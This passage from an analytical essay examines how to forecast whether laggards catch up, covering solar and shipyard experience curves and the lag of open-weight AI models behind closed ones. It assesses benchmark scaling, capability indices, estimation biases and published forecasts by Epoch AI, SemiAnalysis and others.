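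Many of these models already contained Wright's law, but modellers had limited how fast solar power could spread and set minimum costs for it. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. The models also calculate deployment and cost from each other, so if a modeller sets deployment too low, modelled costs stay high, which then seems to justify the low deployment.

Growth in annual solar additions may now have paused. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new capacity in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025, and calls this the first fall in over a decade. The consultancy GlobalData puts the last fall in 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). The main cause is a change in Chinese rules that makes solar producers sell on the open market at much lower prices. BloombergNEF,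 an energy research firm, cut its 2026 forecast from 649 GW in August to 556 GW in November. TaiyangNews reports in *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* that the 2025 *World Energy Outlook* again projects flat additions, of about 540 GW a year to 2035 if current policies continue. That is very close to the IEA's estimate for 2026, so the old assumption of flat additions may be about right this time, at least for a year.

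The pause should eventually make it possible to tell the two laws apart. The IEA expects yearly additions to recover to 632 GW by 2030, which would roughly double total capacity in five years. From about 1976 until the 2010s, total capacity doubled about every two years. If installed capacity is used as a stand-in for the number of modules made, the estimates above give three forecasts for module prices in 2030.

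| Assumption | Fall in module price, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|
| Price falls at its historical yearly rate | 45% |
| Half the historical fall comes from experience, as in the wartime data | 36% |
| All of it comes from experience (Wright's law) | 24% |

Price changes for other reasons may hide these differences for years. American module prices rose 35.1% in three months before new import measures took effect on 4 December 2026, while European prices fell, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Neither change is much evidence of what it costs to make a module.

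### What a late entrant can expect

A late entrant usually has to catch up with a leader whose own costs are still falling as it gains experience. Suppose both have a learning rate of 20% and the same first-unit cost. The leader has made 100 units, the entrant has made 10, and each now makes 10 a year.

| Year | Entrant's cumulative output | Leader's cumulative output | Entrant's cost relative to leader's |
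|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 20 | 110 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 60 | 150 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 110 | 200 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 410 | 500 | 1.07 |

The entrant never matches the leader's cost, because it always has 90 fewer units of experience, though those units make less difference to cost as both totals grow. If the leader has always made 10 units a year, the entrant stays nine years behind. A constant-rate forecast based on the first year, when the entrant's cost falls 20% and the leader's falls 3%, would wrongly predict parity in less than four years.

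Equal sales are a generous assumption, since a supplier with twice the costs will struggle to match the leader's sales. If the leader sells ten times as much as the entrant every year, the ratio of their cumulative outputs stays at ten to one and the entrant's cost stays at 2.1 times the leader's. If the leader doubles its cumulative output each year and the entrant raises its own by half, the cost ratio grows by almost 10% a year. The leader's lower cost wins it the sales that keep its cost lower, which is called lock-in. An entrant can escape if a government buys from it anyway or protects its home market.

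A slightly steeper curve can also let the entrant overtake the leader. If the entrant's cost falls by 25% with each doubling instead of 20%, and both again make 10 units a year, it overtakes the leader after three and a half years. Learning rates vary between producers. During the war they differed more between American shipyards than between types of ship within one yard, which suggests that management mattered.

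Entrants can also learn from the leader's experience through hired staff, suppliers and published methods. Suppose 30% of each producer's output also counts toward the other's experience. The entrant's cost then starts at 1.36 times the leader's instead of 2.10, but it falls by only about 9% in the first year instead of 20%. Fast early gains are a poor measure of how much an entrant is learning from others, because an entrant that has already absorbed more starts further along the curve and improves more slowly.

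The evidence on such spillovers is mixed. In their review of earlier studies, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite strong spillovers between memory-chip firms in different countries. They also cite one study that found only mild spillovers between shipyards. Another study of ships found that spillovers could be quite important, depending on how the researchers measured them.

### AI services and chips

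There is little evidence for experience curves in AI. Several recent studies track the price of running AI models, but they measure it against time rather than amount of use.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of using a model of given capability and speed falls about 71% a year. Almost all of the fall comes from new models. The prices of models already on sale fell 14% a year on a simple average but rose on an average weighted by use. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price at about $30 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates out the effect of better hardware and reports that better algorithms alone cut the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a hard science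 test by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6.8.

Calculating a learning rate from these figures also requires data on cumulative use. A yearly price fall of 71% would imply a learning rate of 31% if the total number of tokens served grew tenfold each year, and 54% if it tripled. Prices also reflect profit margins and promotional discounts, which can change when costs do not.

The trend also depends on the unit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running the best models on standard tests has risen by 3 to 18 times a year because they use far more tokens per question, even though the price per token has fallen. A laggard may therefore face rising costs to match the leader, even as the cost of reaching last year's capability falls.

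The nearest evidence for AI chips comes from older kinds of chip. Lafond and colleagues report learning rates of 38% for memory chips and 44% for transistors, somewhat above the median of 34% for their 51 products. If AI chips behave similarly, producers with little cumulative output, such as China's, could make large percentage gains early on. How much the leader's past output protects it depends on whether experience carries over to new designs. The study that found strong spillovers between memory chip firms found spillovers from one generation to the next in only two of seven cases.

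## Measuring an AI capability gap and estimating how fast it closes

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a score, usually a percentage. Both the size of a capability gap and whether it appears to be closing depend on which benchmarks they choose and how they combine the scores.

### Tests with a ceiling

On the invented test described earlier, the gap halved every year while the laggard stayed exactly a year behind. A ceiling can also hide a laggard that is losing ground. Suppose a model's score p depends on its ability x through the logistic curve

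p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which rises slowly near 0%, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. Epoch AI fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark it uses. The leader's ability rises by 1.5 a year and the laggard's by only 1.2.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's ability | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Laggard's ability | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Leader's score | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
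| Laggard's score | 27% | 55% | 80% | 93% |
| Gap in score (points) | 23 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Gap in ability | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Time lag (months) | 8.0 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 15.2 |

A forecaster who extrapolates the last year's change in score expects parity eight months after year 3, although the laggard is falling 2.4 months further behind every year. The score gap also widens before it shrinks, as Fogelson and colleagues note gaps on bounded measures generally do, so whether a forecaster sees the leader pulling away or the laggard catching up depends on when they look.

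The correction is to turn each score back into an ability with the logit,

x = ln(p/(1 − p)).

In year 1 this gives ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.5 for the leader and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 for the laggard, which recovers the gap of 1.3. The correction matters near the floor as well as the ceiling. In April 2026 the best open-weight models scored 12% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and 46% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line programming. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists scores of 27% and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the leading closed model. The gap is 15 points on both tests, but the logit gap is 1.0 in physics and 0.6 in programming. If the two tests have equally steep curves, the open-weight models were further behind in physics.

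The logit becomes unreliable close to 100%. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer moves a model from 98% to 99% and raises its logit by 0.7, about half a year of the leader's progress in the example. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that scores 95% is much closer to the ceiling than its logit suggests. A harder test therefore helps a forecaster more than a correction to an easy one. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that harder tests involve a compromise too. A thousand questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range of ability than a thousand of similar difficulty, but measure it less precisely.

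### How the use of a capability changes the gap

Even after a good correction, the choice of scale remains open, because a bounded score often has an unbounded counterpart. Fogelson and colleagues show how the two are linked when the unbounded measure is the length of task a model can complete. If a task has n steps and a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps.

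Suppose the laggard makes twice as many errors per step as the leader, and both cut their errors tenfold in a year.

| | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0: error per step | 0.5% | 1% | |
| Year 0: success on a 100-step task | 61% | 37% | 24 points |
| Year 0: longest task at 50% success | 138 steps | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| Year 1: error per step | 0.05% | 0.1% | |
| Year 1: success on a 100-step task | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
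| Year 1: longest task at 50% success | 1,386 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps |

The gap falls to a fifth of its size on one measure and grows tenfold on the other, but the time lag is 3.6 months on both measures in both years.

The gap that matters depends on the use, as it did for the two software engineers. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so someone who wants a strong opponent gains nothing from a better program, even though programs are still improving against one another. In a contest where only the best entry wins, such as a bid for a contract, a tiny lead can be worth as much as a large one. For some dangerous capabilities, such as reliably helping a novice make a weapon, most of the harm may become possible once a model passes a fixed level. In that case, the date when open-weight models reach that level matters more than how far they trail the leader.

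The two measures can also support opposite policies. Fogelson and colleagues argue that restricting a rival's chips only delays its progress on a capability that has a ceiling, provided the rival still benefits from better hardware and methods, but can sustain a lasting gap on a capability that has none. Their result concerns the long run and doesn't predict when the rival would catch up, and they accept that the leader may pull ahead for a long time first. For forecasting a date, the result is mainly a reason to choose the measure before looking at the trend.

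### Indices that combine many tests

Benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so tracking a gap for longer requires combining several of them. The two indices forecasters use most combine benchmarks in different ways.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale using models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, and both tests have logistic curves with a slope of 0.2 per index point. The difference in logits is 2.2 − (−0.85) = 3.05, so the hard test is 3.05/0.2 ≈ 15 points harder. A newer model that takes only the hard test and scores 60% has a logit 1.25 higher than the first model's, so it is about six points ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5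 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, at a medium setting, 150.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the index that Dborin and yaroslavvb used. The index is a weighted average of test scores, so its value depends on which tests are included. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm issued nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, and by October it had removed, upgraded or replaced every test in the January version. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when the firm introduced the January version, because it had replaced saturated tests with harder ones.

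The firm scored four models under both the January version (4.0) and the June version (4.1), and the results show how changing the tests can change a gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the June scores.

| Model | Version 4.0, 30 April 2026 | Version 4.1, 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) | 57 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 54 | 43 |
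| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 52 | 44 |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 doubled from 6 points to 12 in under seven weeks, though neither model had changed. The benchmark had: version 4.1 gave more weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, at which GPT-5.5 was relatively strong. The new tests did not simply favour closed models, since Google's Gemini, also a closed model, lost as many points as Kimi. A forecaster who joined the two versions into one series would have wrongly concluded that open-weight models were rapidly losing ground.

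The usual remedy is to rescore old models on the new version, as yaroslavvb did with version 4.1. This works badly for models near the floor. yaroslavvb had to exclude one small model from early 2024 because the new tests ranked it above models that were clearly stronger at the time. Rescoring is also slow. In early November 2026, *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) listed version 5.0 scores for only 15 of 110 models and kept them separate from scores on the previous version.

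ECI avoids these jumps because old benchmarks stay in the calculation, but it depends more on its statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares its scale to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. This affects level gaps but not time lags. A harder problem is that one number may not be enough. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index and found four separate abilities, including scientific knowledge and carrying out tasks independently. A laggard can be close to the leader on one and far behind on another, and the gap on the index then depends on the mix of tests.

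ECI scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 at 158, with a range of 155 to 166, and Kimi K2.6 at 152, with a range of 148 to 159. To measure the lag, Epoch compared the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the most recent leading closed model that was not clearly better. It recalculated both scores on many random resamples of the data and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This rule gives the four-month average mentioned earlier. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher gives six months. That two-month difference is larger than the one-month increase in the lag that Epoch found between its 2025 and 2026 reports. The index also needs enough test results to score a model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among the strongest open-weight models that spring, did not yet have a score.

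Epoch's daily average lag differs from a lag measured only on release days. If open-weight developers release a new best model every three months, each exactly six months behind, the lag is six months on release days and rises to nine before the next release, so the daily average is 7.5 months.

### Lags on 17 separate benchmarks

Another approach measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using an overall index. The people who run WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, published such an analysis in May 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones, and nearly all its data comes from Epoch's collection.

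The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5 percentage points. They measured the lag at each threshold as the time from when a closed model first passed it to when an open-weight model first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, giving a lag of 4.3 months. If the same pair of models accounted for several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted only one.

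The analysis produced about 110 data points. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It was smallest on both around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same result from July 2024 on and a larger lag before that.

The researchers dated each lag by the open-weight model's release, which is a backward-looking rule. The forward-looking alternative, dating it by the closed model's release, seems more useful because it shows how soon others matched each advance, but it leaves out recent advances that nobody has matched yet. Suppose open-weight models match half of all thresholds after 4 months and the other half after 12, so the true average lag is 8 months. Of the thresholds that closed models passed six months ago, open-weight models have matched only the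 faster half, with an average lag of 4 months. A forward-looking chart would therefore show the lag halving in the past year even though nothing had changed.

In the same example, a backward-looking chart gives the right average as long as closed models pass new thresholds at a steady rate. If that rate doubles every year, the quick matches come from a more recent and therefore larger group of thresholds, and the average falls from 8 months to about 7. The backward-looking lag is therefore somewhat too short when the leader is speeding up. It also covers only the gaps that today's open-weight models have closed, so it doesn't measure how long they will take to match today's closed models.

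The method can also overstate the lag because of the winner's curse. The first model past a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and benchmark operators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances at one. If ten closed models and three open-weight models of equal ability take a test, and random error is typically 2 points, the best closed score will be about 1.4 points higher on average. If closed models gain 2 points a month, that adds 0.7 months to the estimated lag.

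The way benchmark operators run the models may also make the lag look too long. To keep private questions secret, several operators avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that promise not to store data. Some of these companies run the models slightly wrong, which lowers their scores. The researchers could not rule out this bias, which would affect private benchmarks most. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which would make the lag look too long as well.

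Only six of the 17 benchmarks had every model run in the same way by a single independent organisation, and developers reported many of the older scores themselves. A major model missing near a threshold would distort the lag measured there, so an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which data points to keep. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to include more data points. These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain, but they less easily explain why two sets of benchmarks with no tests in common show a similar trend.

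The difference between public and private tests probably comes partly from training on the test. A developer can accidentally train a model on published questions, or deliberately train it on similar ones. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories can keep up on any test they can reproduce as a training exercise, and that they focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American laboratories do. But Lambert considers their models strong, and says overfitting explains only part of their success.

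Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40% in September and raised it to more than half in October. If the lag on the index were a weighted average of a 9-month lag on private tests and a 5-month lag on public ones, these changes alone would raise it from 5.8 months to 6.6 and then to more than 7.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so a public lag may understate the true one. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index but was unavailable to users. The best available model scored 56 and the best open-weight models scored 44, so the gap was 16 points with Claude Fable 5 included and 12 without it.

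In principle, the true lag is the public lag plus the leader's release delay minus the laggard's. If the leader keeps its best models private for three months and the laggard does so for one, a public lag of four months means a true lag of six. A change in these delays can look like catch-up. If the leader starts waiting three months longer before each release, the public lag falls by up to three months even if the true lag stays the same.

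The relevant lag is the public one for a company choosing which model to buy, and the private one for a government worried about what a rival has already built. The distinction also matters for the gap equation because some diffusion depends on access. A follower cannot train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the leading laboratory can query.

### Why fitted closing rates are usually too high

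Even with a perfect measure, a forecaster has to estimate the closing rate, c, from a short record. The usual method is to compare each month's change in the gap with the size of the gap at the start of that month. A gap that shrinks faster when it is wide suggests a high closing rate.

Measurement error produces the same pattern, as De Long argued about the 1870 incomes. Suppose the true gap is always 6, and each month's measurement is 5 or 7 with equal chance. After a reading of 7, the next reading is 6 on average, so the gap appears to shrink. After a reading of 5 it appears to widen. A forecaster with a long record would estimate c at 1, meaning that each month removes the whole distance to the steady lag, although the true gap never moved. More generally, in a long record,

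fitted c = 1 − (1 − c)·V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of the true gap over the record and N is the variance of the measurement error. If the true gap typically varies by 2 points around its average and the measurement error is typically 1 point, V/(V + N) is 0.8. A true closing rate of 0.1 then appears as 0.28.

Short records bias the estimate upwards even when every measurement is exact. The forecaster has to estimate the steady lag from the same few months, and the estimate falls near the middle of whatever those months contain. The gap therefore seems to keep returning to the middle of its own record. A standard approximation for a gap that fluctuates around its steady lag is

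fitted c ≈ c + (4 − 3c)/n,

where n is the number of monthly changes. The table uses c = 0.1 and a steady lag of 3 months, as in the earlier example, where own progress was 0.7. The last column is the own progress that the forecaster would infer, 1 − 3c.

| Monthly changes observed | Average fitted closing rate | Own progress inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | −0.23 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
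| 120 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

The approximation is rough for 12 observations, and the bias is smaller when the gap starts far above its steady lag. The negative figure is still useful as a check, because the laggard's own progress can hardly be negative. The closing rate therefore cannot exceed the leader's speed divided by the steady lag, and a fitted rate above that limit must be wrong.

With two years of data, a forecaster would on average credit too much of the laggard's speed to copying, and so expect a gap of 12 to shrink to about 5 in six months, when it would really shrink to about 8. If the leader stops, the same mistake makes the forecast too long, and closing a gap of 3 would appear to take more than five months instead of 3.6.

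Straight-line forecasts have a different bias, because people tend to publish catch-up forecasts when a gap appears to be closing. Suppose the true lag is constant at four months, and each monthly reading is typically off by a month. Half of all lines fitted to six readings will slope downwards by chance. Those lines fall by an average of 0.19 months per month, which predicts parity in about 21 months. With 24 readings, the average downward slope predicts parity in about 14 years.

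The choice of starting point can have the same effect. yaroslavvb's record contains only 23 releases that set a new open-weight best. A line from the widest lag, 9.8 months in December 2024, to the narrowest, 2.2 months in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. But by June 2026 the lag had widened again to 3.4 months.

### Does a straight line beat assuming no change?

Instead of fitting a trend, a forecaster can assume that the latest value will persist. A compromise is a damped trend, which assumes that the recent change continues but gets smaller by a fixed proportion each period. If a gap is now 12 after shrinking by 0.9 last month, and each month's change is 90% of the one before, the gap will shrink by 0.81 next month, 0.73 the month after, and 8.1 in total. It will level off at 3.9 and never close. The gap equation gives the same path when the leader's speed is steady and the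 closing rate is about 0.1.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared these methods on a related problem, forecasting the individual scores of unchanging models rather than gaps. They took 19 versions of open-weight models and 12 sets of dated questions on subjects such as medicine, law and patents, and scored each model separately on the questions from each year or month. They then used a model's scores on older questions to forecast its score on questions from the next period. They also ran the monthly comparison on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

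| Forecast | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Damped trend | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Persistence (latest score) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2, an AI model trained to forecast | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

For yearly forecasts, the straight line's error was 38% larger than that of persistence, which assumes no change, and the damped trend's error was between the two. For monthly forecasts, the straight line did better than persistence, probably because a single month's score is noisy and a line averages over many months. On LiveCodeBench, the straight line and persistence had almost equal errors.

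Thomas and colleagues separated the error that all 19 models shared, for instance because one year's questions were unusually hard, from the error specific to each model. Shared error cancels out of the gap between two models' scores. With shared error removed, persistence was still 25.5% more accurate than the historical average for yearly forecasts, but only 3.3% more accurate for monthly ones. Chronos-2 was about 23% more accurate in both cases. A single month's gap between two models is therefore a poor guide to the next month's, and it is better to average several months.

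These comparisons test forecasts only one period ahead, but a catch-up forecast may extend a trend through dozens of months. The forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows with every month, so the straight line's good results for the next month are weak evidence that it can predict a date two years away.

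## Open-weight and closed models, the forecasts and what happened

Open-weight developers have far less compute than the closed developers they follow. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More compute generally makes better models, so the closed developers' lead should have grown. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert, who builds open models, is surprised that it had not.

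### What helps the followers

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, points out that a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a new training method halves the compute everyone needs, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold.

Methods spread through papers, staff who change jobs, and outsiders who reverse-engineer finished products. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. A follower needs less compute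 partly because it already knows that the approach works.

A developer that understood a new method on the day it appeared would still need a new training run to copy it, and Ho supposes that run takes three months. That delay alone is about as long as the lags Epoch measures. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

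Known capabilities also get cheaper to reproduce. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis gives the example of Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released two months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year.

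Distillation helps followers more directly, by letting them train on the leader's own outputs. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, and the results show how much of R1's ability they kept. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, with AIME the harder, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
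|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | 70% | 94% | 59% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but does little better than guessing on GPQA, which has four options per question. Estimates of how much compute distillation saves therefore depend heavily on the test. Looking across several tests, Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of data. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it.

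Opinions differ on how much of the catch-up distillation explains. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thought constant distillation probably accounted for a large portion of it but was becoming less relevant. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and a follower has to build the practice environments itself. A few months later, in the Interconnects list of bets, Lambert went further, writing that distillation was "not a panacea" and that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models. Cloutier and colleagues give distillation more weight, citing it as one reason that no laboratory's advances stay secret for long.

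Suppose own progress in the gap equation is 0.2 and the closing rate is 0.2 a month, so the steady lag is four months. If distillation supplies a tenth of the closing rate and closed developers block it, the steady lag rises to 4.4 months. If it supplies three-quarters, the steady lag rises to 16 months, and the actual lag reaches about nine months after a year. A stable lag is consistent with either share. A period in which closed developers withheld their best models, or stopped others from training on their outputs, would be much more informative.

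Public tests also help followers by giving them a common target. A developer can see how far behind it is in each skill and train for that skill. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories have a particular reason to do this, because investors and users want evidence that the laboratories are keeping up.

### Do developers catch up where they lag?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* tests this on LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, using eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Whenever a developer's top-rated model changed, the researchers compared the new model with the old one in each category. Twelve developers made at least four such changes, giving 106 releases and 848 comparisons. The researchers related each improvement to how far the old model had trailed the best rival, controlling for each developer's usual strength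 in a category and for anything that affected a whole category in a given quarter.

Measurement error could produce some of the catch-up they found, as it can in any fitted closing rate. To measure this, the researchers split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. Chance alone produced a slope of about 0.10, compared with the 0.48 they had found. The fitted slope was higher for releases in 2026 (0.85) than in 2025 (0.46).

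This looks like the gap equation, but a further regression suggests something else. If a follower closes a share c of its gap to a rival with each release, then

new rating = own progress + (1 − c) × old rating + c × rival's rating.

If the laggard catches up by copying, the weights on its old rating and its rival's rating should add up to one. The estimated weight on the old rating was 0.36, which implies that c is 0.64, so the weight on the rival's rating should also be 0.64. The estimate was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12, so a true value above about 0.15 is unlikely. The pattern therefore fits diminishing returns better than copying.

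The regression could miss some copying. If every developer adopted the same published method and improved in all categories at once, it would attribute the gain to the quarter rather than to the leader. The regression also doesn't distinguish open-weight from closed developers, so it doesn't measure the open-weight lag. Because the data are observational, the researchers do not claim that competition on the leaderboard causes developers to catch up.

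### Epoch's estimates: a year, three months, four months

Epoch AI has estimated the open-weight lag repeatedly since 2024. TIME reported its first estimate, and Epoch AI published the second in October 2025.

| Published | Lag | Period covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About a year | Models released since 2018 | Time for open models to match closed ones on individual tests, with a comparison of training compute |
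| October 2025 | 3 months (3.5 before rounding, 90% range 1.1 to 5.3) | January 2023 to October 2025 | Time between the open-weight and closed records on ECI, averaged over score levels; a difference within the margin of error counts as level |
| May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) | January to May 2026 | Same index, averaged over days; the open-weight model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of resamples |

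Most of the apparent fall in the lag between the first two estimates, from a year to three months, must come from the change of method, because the estimates cover much of the same period. Even if the lag had been 12 months until November 2024 and zero afterwards, the average from January 2023 to October 2025 would have been nearly eight months, not three and a half. This calculation is rough, because Epoch averaged over score levels, not days.

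Estimates of how far an open-weight model lags closed ones can depend heavily on the method, as they did for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. TIME reported that it took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka's index put Llama 71 days behind at release, the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. Epoch AI later rated it level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. The 16 months measure how long it took to reach GPT-4's level, but by then Llama had passed that level, and the closed models that matched Llama were much newer.

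The small increase from three months to four is no more reliable, since the October estimate covers nearly three years and the May estimate covers five months. Both estimates also favour the follower by counting near-ties as ties. The May figures imply that closed models gain 2 points a month, but Epoch AI estimates directly that they have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 a month. At that rate, an 8-point gap is nearly seven months of progress. The stricter estimate of six months is therefore probably better.

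In 2024 TIME wrote that the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. Meta did so in April 2025. Its largest released version, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.5 on ECI, below both the 136.2 of a DeepSeek model released 12 days earlier and the 134.6 of OpenAI's o1-preview, released nearly seven months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues describe Maverick as ending the momentum that DeepSeek's R1 had created. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model. The companies that kept open-weight models close to the frontier were Chinese, and the 2024 coverage had mentioned them mainly for adapting Meta's models or building competitive ones of their own.

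### Doubleword's straight line

Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew the line that put parity at about 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two days earlier Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, which was 175 days behind.

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, while Dborin had used Artificial Analysis's headline index. The results are therefore not strictly comparable, but the best open-weight model scored 8% less than the leader, and the change of index seems unlikely to explain that whole gap.

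Dborin had found the reason for doubt in the same data. The lag on the coding tests had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had risen moderately, and the average over all 18 had stayed flat at just under five months. The headline index improved largely because of one group of tests. Also in June 2026, *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart using ECI, and the sharp fall at the end disappeared.

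### SemiAnalysis's halving rule

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, because tests from one era are too easy for the next era's models. They ran most of the tests themselves and set the best result of each era to 100. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era.

| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time |
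|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (long tasks with tools) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, alternative start | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

They conclude that the closing time halves with each era. The 17 months run from OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in March 2023. Many rules can fit three points, and these three depend on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, so there is a good case for treating it as the model to match, which gives a closing time of six months. In the first era, the last closed model was GPT-4o, which DeepSeek V3 roughly matched after seven and a half months. Starting from GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.2 gives closing times of 7.5, 8.5 and 6 months,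 with no halving.

If the rule held, open-weight models would match the first model of the next era in about 2.4 months. That is shorter than the three-month training run Ho assumes, so followers would have to start copying before the leader released its model. Cloutier and colleagues treat the third era as running to the present, so no later release is a clean test of the rule, but Anthropic's releases since June 2026 give some idea of whether it holds.

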